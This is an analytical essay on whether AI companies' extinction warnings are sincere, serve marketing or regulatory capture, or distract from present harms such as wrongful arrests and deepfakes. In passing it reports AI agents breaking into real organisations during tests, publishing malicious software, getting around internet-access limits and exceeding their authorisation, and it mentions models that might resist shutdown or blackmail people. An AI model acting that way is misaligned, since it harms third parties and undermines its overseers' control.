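When Jacob Coxon wrote in September 2026 that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, he added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Critics had pointed out for years that a company that calls its product powerful enough to end the world is also implying that it's worth a great deal of money. Some critics think the warnings mainly attract investors. Others think they lead to rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, or shift the blame for accidents from the company to its machines. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

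### From criti-hype to the two-sided coin

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay called "You're Doing It Wrong". In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), the British socialist writer Richard Seymour quotes Vinsel's definition of it as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Vinsel was writing mainly about academics and journalists who accepted companies' claims about technologies such as social media and gene editing, but treated them as reasons for fear instead of hope. Without anyone having to plan it, the critics got attention and the companies got outside support for the claim that their products worked.

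The word means something different when people apply it to the companies' own staff. An outside critic who repeats a company's inflated claims is gullible, but an executive can find out what his product does, so the charge against him is that he exaggerates for gain. The presenters of Vice's podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* merged these two charges when they introduced Vinsel's idea by saying that people tell you a technology could ruin us all when they are selling something.

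In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make the broader claim that doomers and boosters are "two sides of the same coin". They say both groups believe that the development of AI is inevitable, that the technology will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will eventually do us good if we handle it well. *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), a reading list for anxious friends, repeats the key passage.

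This is a fair description of Dario Amodei, who warns about AI while building it. It doesn't fit Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that people can and should stop the development of superintelligence, and that it will end badly if they don't. They share with Amodei only the belief that the technology will be powerful, and opponents can share a belief because it is true. Edward Teller wanted the United States to build a hydrogen bomb and Robert Oppenheimer advised against it, but both correctly expected such a bomb to be enormously destructive.

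Bender and Hanna reject the shared belief because they think the evidence for the doomers' scenarios is thin or even nonexistent. That is a claim about what AI can do, and the image of the coin doesn't support it.

Seymour published his article eight days after Coxon's resignation. He doesn't doubt that Coxon and his former colleague Evan Hubinger mean what they say. He asks instead why people go on building something they fear, and answers that "the risk is the justification". They reason that if careful developers stop, careless ones will build it first, so each warning about AI becomes a reason to fund the company that issued it. This is the best part of his case, because it explains how a sincere belief can serve a commercial purpose.

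Seymour's argument about goals is less persuasive. He says that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, and that researchers describe a regular pattern in its output as a goal and then treat the description as a cause. A thermostat has no inner life, but it turns the heating on, and a faulty one can overheat the house. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of his article, reports that Seymour thinks the programs that attacked Hugging Face did what OpenAI had set them up to do. This is only partly true, since the programs had to leave the test to carry out the attack.

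### Does fear raise money?

Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, gives the simplest version of the commercial argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history must be selling the most powerful technologies in history, or investors would have nothing to pay for. If AI can wipe out civilisation, he jokes, it can surely handle some work emails. He thinks the warnings help sell AI whether or not the speakers intend it, and accepts that the risks can also be real.

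He has also studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, which fit his argument less well. Their themes include efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, and in some of them AI organises a book club or writes a child's fan letter. If talk of extinction works as advertising, it probably works on investors, recruits and governments, since companies choose much cosier material for commercials aimed at customers.

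The warnings have not deterred investors. Anthropic's revenue rose from $4.6 billion in 2025 to more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to NDTV's *IPO-Bound Anthropic Warns Of 'Existential Risks To Humanity'*. In November the company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, and that this fell to $1.3 trillion by the end of the first day's trading. Private investors had reportedly valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion earlier that month.

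The first-half accounts look much worse, with a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. But Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that most of this loss was an accounting effect. Anthropic had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, so the value of the debt rose with the value of the shares. The company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in those six months.

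Alarm and investment grew together, but the products improved at the same time. Five customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and buyers that large can test whether the product is worth the price. Other technology companies have done very well without predicting disaster. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies most of the chips used for AI, told *The New Yorker* the same year that he had never worried about the technology.

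A company can also advertise how powerful its AI is without frightening anyone. Seymour's own example is OpenAI's claim to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. He objects that the company had built on the work of two mathematicians and that nobody had yet reviewed the result. If he is right, the claim is ordinary hype that doesn't involve a warning of catastrophe.

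OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering a sale of shares when the alarm of September 2026 came. According to Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026), an article in an Israeli business newspaper, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a sale that year, mainly because of growing concern about safety, though he may already have planned the delay. Anthropic went ahead. Altman's explanation would be an odd one to offer investors if fear were simply good for share sales.

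A prospectus is a good place to look for a sales pitch because a company uses it to ask the public for money. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also mentioned models that might resist shutdown or blackmail people. The risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

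The section's length proves little, since the second-longest in the same comparison, at 50,400 words, belongs to a quantum computing company. American law requires companies to disclose important risks, and shareholders can sue over those they leave out, so a cautious lawyer would include extinction even if nobody in marketing wanted it. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misaligned models mostly as a routine problem, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He concludes that the company was playing down the danger.

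Yet the filing does contain a pitch. Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), reads Anthropic as suggesting that it is best placed to deal with the risk. Seymour describes the same reasoning. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

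### Models too dangerous to release

Critics often point to models that companies announced and then withheld. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could write several fairly coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version because people might use it for fake news, spam or impersonation. A month later OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion. By August two young computer scientists had published their own copy of the model. OpenAI released the full version in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

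This sequence fits the sales-pitch explanation well. It also fits a less cynical one, in which OpenAI tested a cautious way of publishing on a model that turned out not to need it. The company called the decision an experiment at the time. Either way, OpenAI was warning about misuse by people, so the episode is weak evidence about warnings of runaway AI.

Anthropic did something similar in the spring of 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. It withheld the model from general release, citing its ability to find and exploit security holes, and gave access to selected organisations that could use it to repair their software. Outsiders had trouble checking that claim. Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on the safety of AI systems whose Channel 4 interview Bender and colleagues recommend, complained that the language about Mythos was "purposely vague".

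Events went differently than in 2019. In July, as Anadolu Agency reported, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. One of them, Mythos 5, a successor to the Preview, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The spring announcement probably did impress customers and investors, but it also seems to have been roughly right about what such models could do.

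### Do warnings buy favourable rules?

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. A costly safety law could give large AI developers such an advantage. If compliance costs $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $33 billion spends 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million spends 10%. The law might then protect the large company from competition even if it doesn't make anyone safer.

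In 2023, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, accused some big companies of stoking fear of AI because they would rather not compete with open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. TechNewsWorld's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI* quotes him as saying they are "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider reports that he thought they hoped to trigger strict regulation. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, made much the same charge that autumn against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

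Two years later, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same accusation. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Pietsch (2025) in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

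All three accusers had interests of their own. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups, Meta was giving away its models, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Their accusation still deserves checking against how the companies acted on actual bills.

In 2023 *Time* obtained documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. The company had argued in 2022 that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 should not count as high-risk in itself. In 2024 a California bill, SB 1047, would have required precautions against catastrophic harm. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have had to comply. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it.

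In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in October Amodei rejected Sacks's charge and pointed out that the law exempted companies with annual revenue under $500 million. The exemption removes most of the advantage in the arithmetic above, because the start-up now pays little or nothing while Anthropic pays in full.

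The companies and their allies have also spent money on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a political group that began in 2025 with more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favours regulation.

On this record, most of the large developers have usually tried to weaken or stop strict laws rather than use fear to obtain them. That is a problem for their defenders too, because people who truly expect a catastrophe might be expected to welcome a law against it. The charge of regulatory capture is weak against OpenAI, but its lobbying makes its warnings harder to take at face value. Anthropic's support for regulation fits its stated beliefs, though a company that sells itself as the careful one also gains when the law requires care.

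OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, according to Reuters. Whether its position changed depends on the terms it would accept, since a national law can be stricter than state laws or replace them with weaker rules.

### Who gets the blame?

An essay in The Contrarian makes a different accusation, that talking about what a superintelligent machine might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now. It borrows the writer Dan Davies's term "accountability sink", which means an arrangement that lets people pass responsibility along until nobody holds it. On this reading, OpenAI could have described the Hugging Face break-in as a crime committed with a weapon it had made, but instead presented its AI as a mysterious creature that it had discovered and needed more resources to control.

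This fits some of OpenAI's language, such as its description of the break-in as a warning shot for the world. But the tactic, if it was one, did not work very well. Within weeks a Senate inquiry into OpenAI had begun, and reporters wrote at length about the safeguards the company had removed. Hou and colleagues also found little sign in their experiment that human-like wording changes whom readers blame for harm.

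Warnings can even make a company easier to blame. Negligence cases often depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm, and a company that has publicly predicted that its models might attack other people's computers will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen such an attack. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that people may sue it over harm its models cause. A company that wanted only to avoid responsibility would do better to call its models harmless for as long as it could.

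### Warnings that cost the speaker something

A warning is more convincing when the speaker loses by giving it. Coxon, who resigned two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, said he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. As it turned out, those shares would have been on sale to the public by November. Palazzolo, in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, expected the offering to make many Anthropic employees millionaires, or even billionaires.

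His sacrifice was incomplete, because he kept his OpenAI shares. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" and explained that he liked money. After people mocked him online, he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. A cynic could point out that he may later work for one of them. But if he had wanted to get rich from AI hype, he could have stayed in his job for two more months.

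Coxon was also more careful than his reputation suggests. In Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he says he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep ahead of rivals, but he feared that pressure to move fast would lead teams to cut corners. Similar to Seymour's critique, he also thought the industry was sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this could serve as an excuse to push ahead.

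Many people who give such warnings have never worked for an AI company, or have left one to speak freely. Ball notes that Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that it was "demonstrably false" to call the idea of extinction a corporate stunt, because the worry was decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic (openparliament.ca). Butler, Turing and Wiener had all expressed it long before either company existed. Krueger accepted that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Their companies may also have amplified the fear and profited from it.

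*AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026), which Jacobin published the day after Seymour's article, makes this case to readers on the left. Phillips understands why they are suspicious. They have lived through expensive hype about cryptocurrency and Meta's virtual world, and through predictions of doom from overpopulation, nanotechnology and a particle collider. But he writes that the moral of the boy who cried wolf was never that there are no wolves, and he argues that people should look at the evidence each time, even if they are tired of false alarms.

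The Y2K bug is a doubtful example among the false alarms Phillips lists. It caused little damage in January 2000 partly because programmers had spent years repairing it, so the warnings may have worked. The independent witnesses he cites also support a narrower conclusion than that AI could cause extinction. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned about risks to the banks' systems, and the UK AI Security Institute has turned towards the threat of cyberattack. Phillips acknowledges this, and argues that AI could be far more dangerous than critics of criti-hype admit even if it never threatens to kill everyone.

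People outside the companies, including critics of AI hype, also have incentives. Researchers need grants, writers sell books, and The Contrarian notes that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares and Yudkowsky work, has received millions of dollars from Silicon Valley donors.

Caution can also disrupt a company's plans. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a wider pause, covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. Days later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned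 for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

These decisions gave rivals time to catch up, and OpenAI could not earn anything from GPT-6.1 Astra while it was withheld, which is hard to explain as marketing. There are other explanations, though. OpenAI was under investigation, its customers were nervous, and another break-in might have hurt it more than a delay. Withholding a model can also impress people, as it did with GPT-2. And OpenAI had another model to sell in the meantime, GPT-6 Astra, which it had begun to release on 3 September, between the two pauses.

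A company gives up less by calling for everyone to slow down together, because no developer loses ground to the others if all of them pause. The Contrarian suggests that a slowdown might even help a company increase its profits before it sells shares. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will let in outside evaluators whether or not others do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. That policy is reasonable if a lone pause would achieve nothing, but it makes Amodei's call for a slower pace weaker evidence of his beliefs than a pause by Anthropic alone would be.

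### How much should a warning or a pause count?

We can weigh such evidence by asking how likely it would be if an executive believes his warning and how likely if he is only marketing. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the starting odds that he believes the warning by this ratio gives the new odds. All the numbers here are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

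| What the company does | Chance if he believes it | Chance if it is marketing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a public warning | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Pauses at a real cost | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| Pauses while under investigation | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Never pauses | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Somebody who initially thinks it 50% likely that the executive is sincere should raise that to 60% after the warning, and to 90% after a costly pause. A more suspicious person who starts at 20% should move to 27% after the warning and 69% after the pause. The warning changes neither person's estimate much because warnings are easy to give.

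The third row is closer to OpenAI's situation in September 2026. Outside pressure makes a pause more likely whatever the executive believes, so the pause reveals less about him, and the person who began at even odds ends up 75% confident that he is sincere. If a pause counts in favour of sincerity, a company's failure to pause must count against it, as in the last row, but only a little, because even believers often have reasons to carry on.

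Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten warnings from people who have never met would multiply the odds by about 58, but ten posts from one company's press office are closer to a single warning, so their combined factor should be nearer to 1.5. The example also treats belief and marketing as alternatives, but an executive can believe in a danger and also notice that talking about it helps him raise money. Serazio and Seymour both think this happens. We would then need to judge how much the executive exaggerates, and a pause is little evidence of that.

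### From sincerity to danger

The people who issue the warnings may be entirely sincere. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport quotes Samuel Marks, an engineer at Anthropic, who wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that senior employees are generally the most concerned. Newport takes the developers at their word and is appalled that they have no interest in stopping.

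Marks's observation is hard to interpret. Senior employees know more about the technology, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also tend to own more shares. And Anthropic was founded by people who worried about AI and has attracted others who feel the same, so we should expect to find worried people there whether or not they are right. Even completely sincere alarm may therefore add little evidence. Suppose, again for illustration, that informed staff would be alarmed with a probability of 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.4 if it isn't. Their alarm would then double the odds of danger, and someone who had put the danger at 5% would move to about 10%. If the company hires mostly people who are already worried, the second probability might be 0.7, and the same person would move only to about 6%.

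Neither a speaker's sincerity nor his financial interest shows whether a warning is true. Soares and Yudkowsky answer the charge of fear-mongering in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that whether a danger is real doesn't depend on whether discussing it is profitable. To find out, one has to study the technology and ask, for example, whether anyone can build an AI that would stay friendly after it surpassed human intelligence. They say they advised Altman and Elon Musk against starting OpenAI, and they readily call AI executives two-faced. Their example is Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, but left that threat out when he listed privacy, disinformation and other concerns to Congress in 2023. Someone trying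 to frighten lawmakers into helping him would be unlikely to omit the most frightening threat.

Their logic is sound, but they don't apply it consistently. In the same answer, they cite a Nobel laureate, whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers as a reason to take the danger seriously. That is an appeal to testimony, whose value depends on the witness's motives and knowledge. Motives matter most for claims about unreleased models, where the company may be the only witness, and least where outsiders can examine the evidence themselves, as with a published argument about goals or a model that anyone may test. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to let in outside evaluators, who could reduce reliance on the companies' word if the companies allow them to publish their findings.

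## Does talk of runaway AI distract from present harms?

Researchers use the term "distraction hypothesis" for the claim that warnings about runaway AI draw attention away from people already harmed by AI, who need it. A warning can do this damage even if it is sincere and correct.

The claim spread quickly in June 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction. A *Nature* editorial that month was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial complained that doomsday talk encourages countries to race one another, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. It also complained that a narrow group of executives and technologists had come to dominate the discussion. Price and Connelly (2023) replied in *Nature and the Machines*. Also in June, at the digital-rights conference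 RightsCon, Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* that company laboratories publish research that outsiders cannot reproduce, people who fear extinction cite it, and this diverts regulators to "imaginary scenarios". Hanna and Bender thought this had already happened in the summer of 2023, when AI companies made voluntary promises to President Biden that hinted at apocalypse and committed them to very little.

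Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* gave a simpler mechanism that requires no scheming. People and institutions have finite attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a frightening topic can crowd out duller ones. Ball (2026) revived the complaint in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, a few days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Ball cites Jack Stilgoe of University College London, who says claims about existential threats may create a smokescreen whether or not anybody intends it.

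### Three present harms

Hanna and Bender put wrongful arrests first on their list. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after facial recognition software picked out his photograph and the victim then identified him. According to *The New York Times*, he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had described, and his phone placed him about 12 miles away at the time. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors eventually dropped the case. By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States. The true number may be higher, because police do not always disclose that they used the software.

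They also named deepfake pornography, and Ball adds AI-made images of child abuse. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. The figure for children therefore rests on only about 100 images, and sampling error alone could move it by a fifth in either direction, but the scale is still clear. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training, which makes him a strong example for critics of people who worry about future AI while their own AI does harm now.

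Later critics have turned to what chatbots do to their users. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility. In October the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The number doesn't show how many of them the chatbot harmed, since people already in despair may turn to it, and it may help some of them.

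### The argument's premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument as two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from real harms. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect | Does it occur? | Does talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
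|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation | Not shown; money could go to both problems |
| Executives dominate policy debate and ask to regulate themselves | Partly; academics, politicians and campaigners take part too | Probably not; executives in tobacco and energy also had great influence | It could |
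| Companies steer debate towards future risks | Little evidence that they do so consistently | Doubtful; companies have used other tactics | Somewhat, if they also played down present harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

On the companies' tactics, they cite a complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who said the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about risks. A company that wanted everyone to talk about danger would not need such agreements. On politicians, they point to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

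They also reject the second step, because attention is not always zero-sum. Someone who starts to worry about one danger from a technology may begin to notice others. They still allow for some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning racist text out of a model's training data is a sensible priority for someone worried about bias but may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Overall, they judge the claims "largely unsupported".

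That verdict is fair to the argument they reconstruct, and they are right to ask about causes, because critics often note only that two things grew together. But some of their evidence is thin. To show that companies care about present harms, they cite Google's apology for a biased image generator, which is a single case. They also rely on President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. More importantly, none of the four effects captures *Noema*'s point about finite attention. A newspaper has one front page and a committee has a limited number of hearings, so a story about extinction could push out a story about false arrests even if no executive spoke and no investor paid.

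Whether talk of runaway AI distracts from present harms may depend on whose attention we mean. Readers might stay just as worried about deepfakes while foundations stop funding research on them, or foundations might keep funding it while legislators lose interest. So it makes sense to look separately at individuals, institutions and law.

### What people worry about

The best evidence on whether talk of runaway AI distracts individuals comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

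In each experiment, one group read five headlines with opening lines about AI as a catastrophic threat, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups. All participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits.

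In the first experiment, in February, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans how likely AI was to cause or be capable of causing each outcome, on a scale from 1 to 5. They came to think this question mixed up two things. In May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant it would be if it happened, both on scales from 1 to 10. In June, they put all three questions to 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once.

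The table shows how much the headlines about catastrophe moved the average rating. The adjusted p-value is roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the headlines had no effect, raised to account for the number of hypotheses. The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and at the usual 5% threshold about three of them would appear to succeed by luck.

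| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
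| Impact, immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe. Most ratings of immediate risks also rose slightly, and in Study 1 the rise was clear. If the headlines had distracted people from those risks, the ratings should have fallen. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally.

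One result does suggest a distraction effect. In Study 2, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value of 0.051 just misses the usual threshold, but the threshold is a convention, and a critic of AI hype could reasonably call this the effect she had predicted. Study 3 tested for it again in a larger sample and found a small change in the opposite direction. Calculated from the published figures, the plausible range in Study 3 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, which rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2 but not a smaller one.

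The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so differences between the studies may have contributed. Each participant rated one statement of each kind in Study 2 but all of the statements in Study 3, and half of the participants in Study 2 were British. Hoes and Gilardi accurately conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, but their paper's title makes a stronger claim.

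The design also limits what the experiments can show about finite attention. Participants could give both kinds of risk a 9, because a high rating for one did not require a lower rating for the other. But an editor with one free slot who runs a story about extinction may have to leave out one about false arrests. Comparing participants with a control group that read nothing misses the effect of losing that other story.

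Participants also answered right after a single reading, and five headlines are few compared with the months of coverage that all of them, including the control group, had already lived through. Repeated exposure might reduce concern about present harms in a way that one session can't show, or it might increase concern about AI in general. The participants were also members of the public, who don't award grants or draft bills.

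### Funding, research and expert panels

Much of the early evidence on institutions dates from late 2023, including an analysis that Swoboda and colleagues rely on. Its author worked in AI governance and admitted to being closer to the people who worry about extinction. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen after the warnings that spring. Prominent critics such as Bender kept gaining Twitter followers, some faster than before.

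The analysis also tried to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics. Most effects could not be distinguished from zero. As interest in extinction rose, searches about copyright fell somewhat, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by about as much. These estimates assume that no unmeasured factor affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in a year when AI was constantly in the news. The author called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

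Grants are better evidence, because a foundation can't spend the same money twice. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Foundations take months to decide, so the second grant may have been under discussion before the alarm about runaway AI began, but that can't explain later funding. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI's effects on jobs, schools and democracy.

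The share of funding that goes to present harms can still fall when the total grows. If funding for present harms doubles while funding for work on extinction quadruples, nobody has lost a grant, but work on present harms has a smaller share and perhaps less influence. A critic who says that her field is being crowded out might mean that it has lost funding or that its share has fallen. Testing the claim about share would require counting both kinds of funding over the same years, with the same rules for classifying grants that serve both purposes.

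In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that research documents a wide range of real harms, while the most prominent efforts to govern AI, such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, focus on technical safety and speculative catastrophe. They call this a "visibility gap". To fill it, they reviewed 167 papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage.

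The review supports only the first half of their claim. They counted papers about harms but did not measure how much space each risk received in the summit's documents or anyone else's. If anything, their collection shows that researchers kept studying present harms. It can't show more than that because it ends in October 2023 and came from a search for papers about harms.

The summit's agenda gives the critics some support. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments could better deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues compare this to climate summits, which put global warming ahead of habitat loss and air pollution. The organisers' defence holds only if those other bodies do deal with those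 problems. The summit also led to an expert report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, which is some evidence for the organisers because it has covered deepfakes, privacy and the labour market alongside loss of control.

The most concrete case of an institution dropping a present harm came in February 2025, when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on the most serious risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute narrowed its work, as the critics feared, but the same announcement created a team to study the criminal use of AI, including fraud and child abuse images, both of which Ball lists among the neglected dangers. Ministers explained the change by national security, not by runaway AI, so talk of extinction was at most one reason for it.

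Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) argue more broadly that talk of existential risk is already shaping policy and drawing attention away from present harms. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support, and little interest in who owns the technology or how people use it. That is a useful criticism of the papers, but their evidence about policy is a set of examples: Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech; Bengio chaired a working group on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI; and California debated the bill that Newsom vetoed. These examples show that the warnings have influence, but not that other concerns lost influence as a result.

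One example from Bareis and colleagues seems to be wrong. They say that Vice President JD Vance's ties to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. But Andreessen is an AI booster whose firm has helped pay for a campaign against strict AI laws, and the Trump administration has mostly dismissed fears of existential risk.

Experts asked about many AI risks together still appear to take the mundane ones seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected ratings from 272 specialists in several countries. Dangerous capabilities, which might cause mass harm through malicious people, misaligned systems or failure, received an average severity rating of 3.49 out of 5, and false information received 3.44. The estimated chance of catastrophic harm differed more, at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and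 12.8% for false information. Because the questionnaire listed the risks, the results don't show which ones the specialists would have raised unprompted, or which they work on, but they do show that people can take one danger seriously without dismissing the other.

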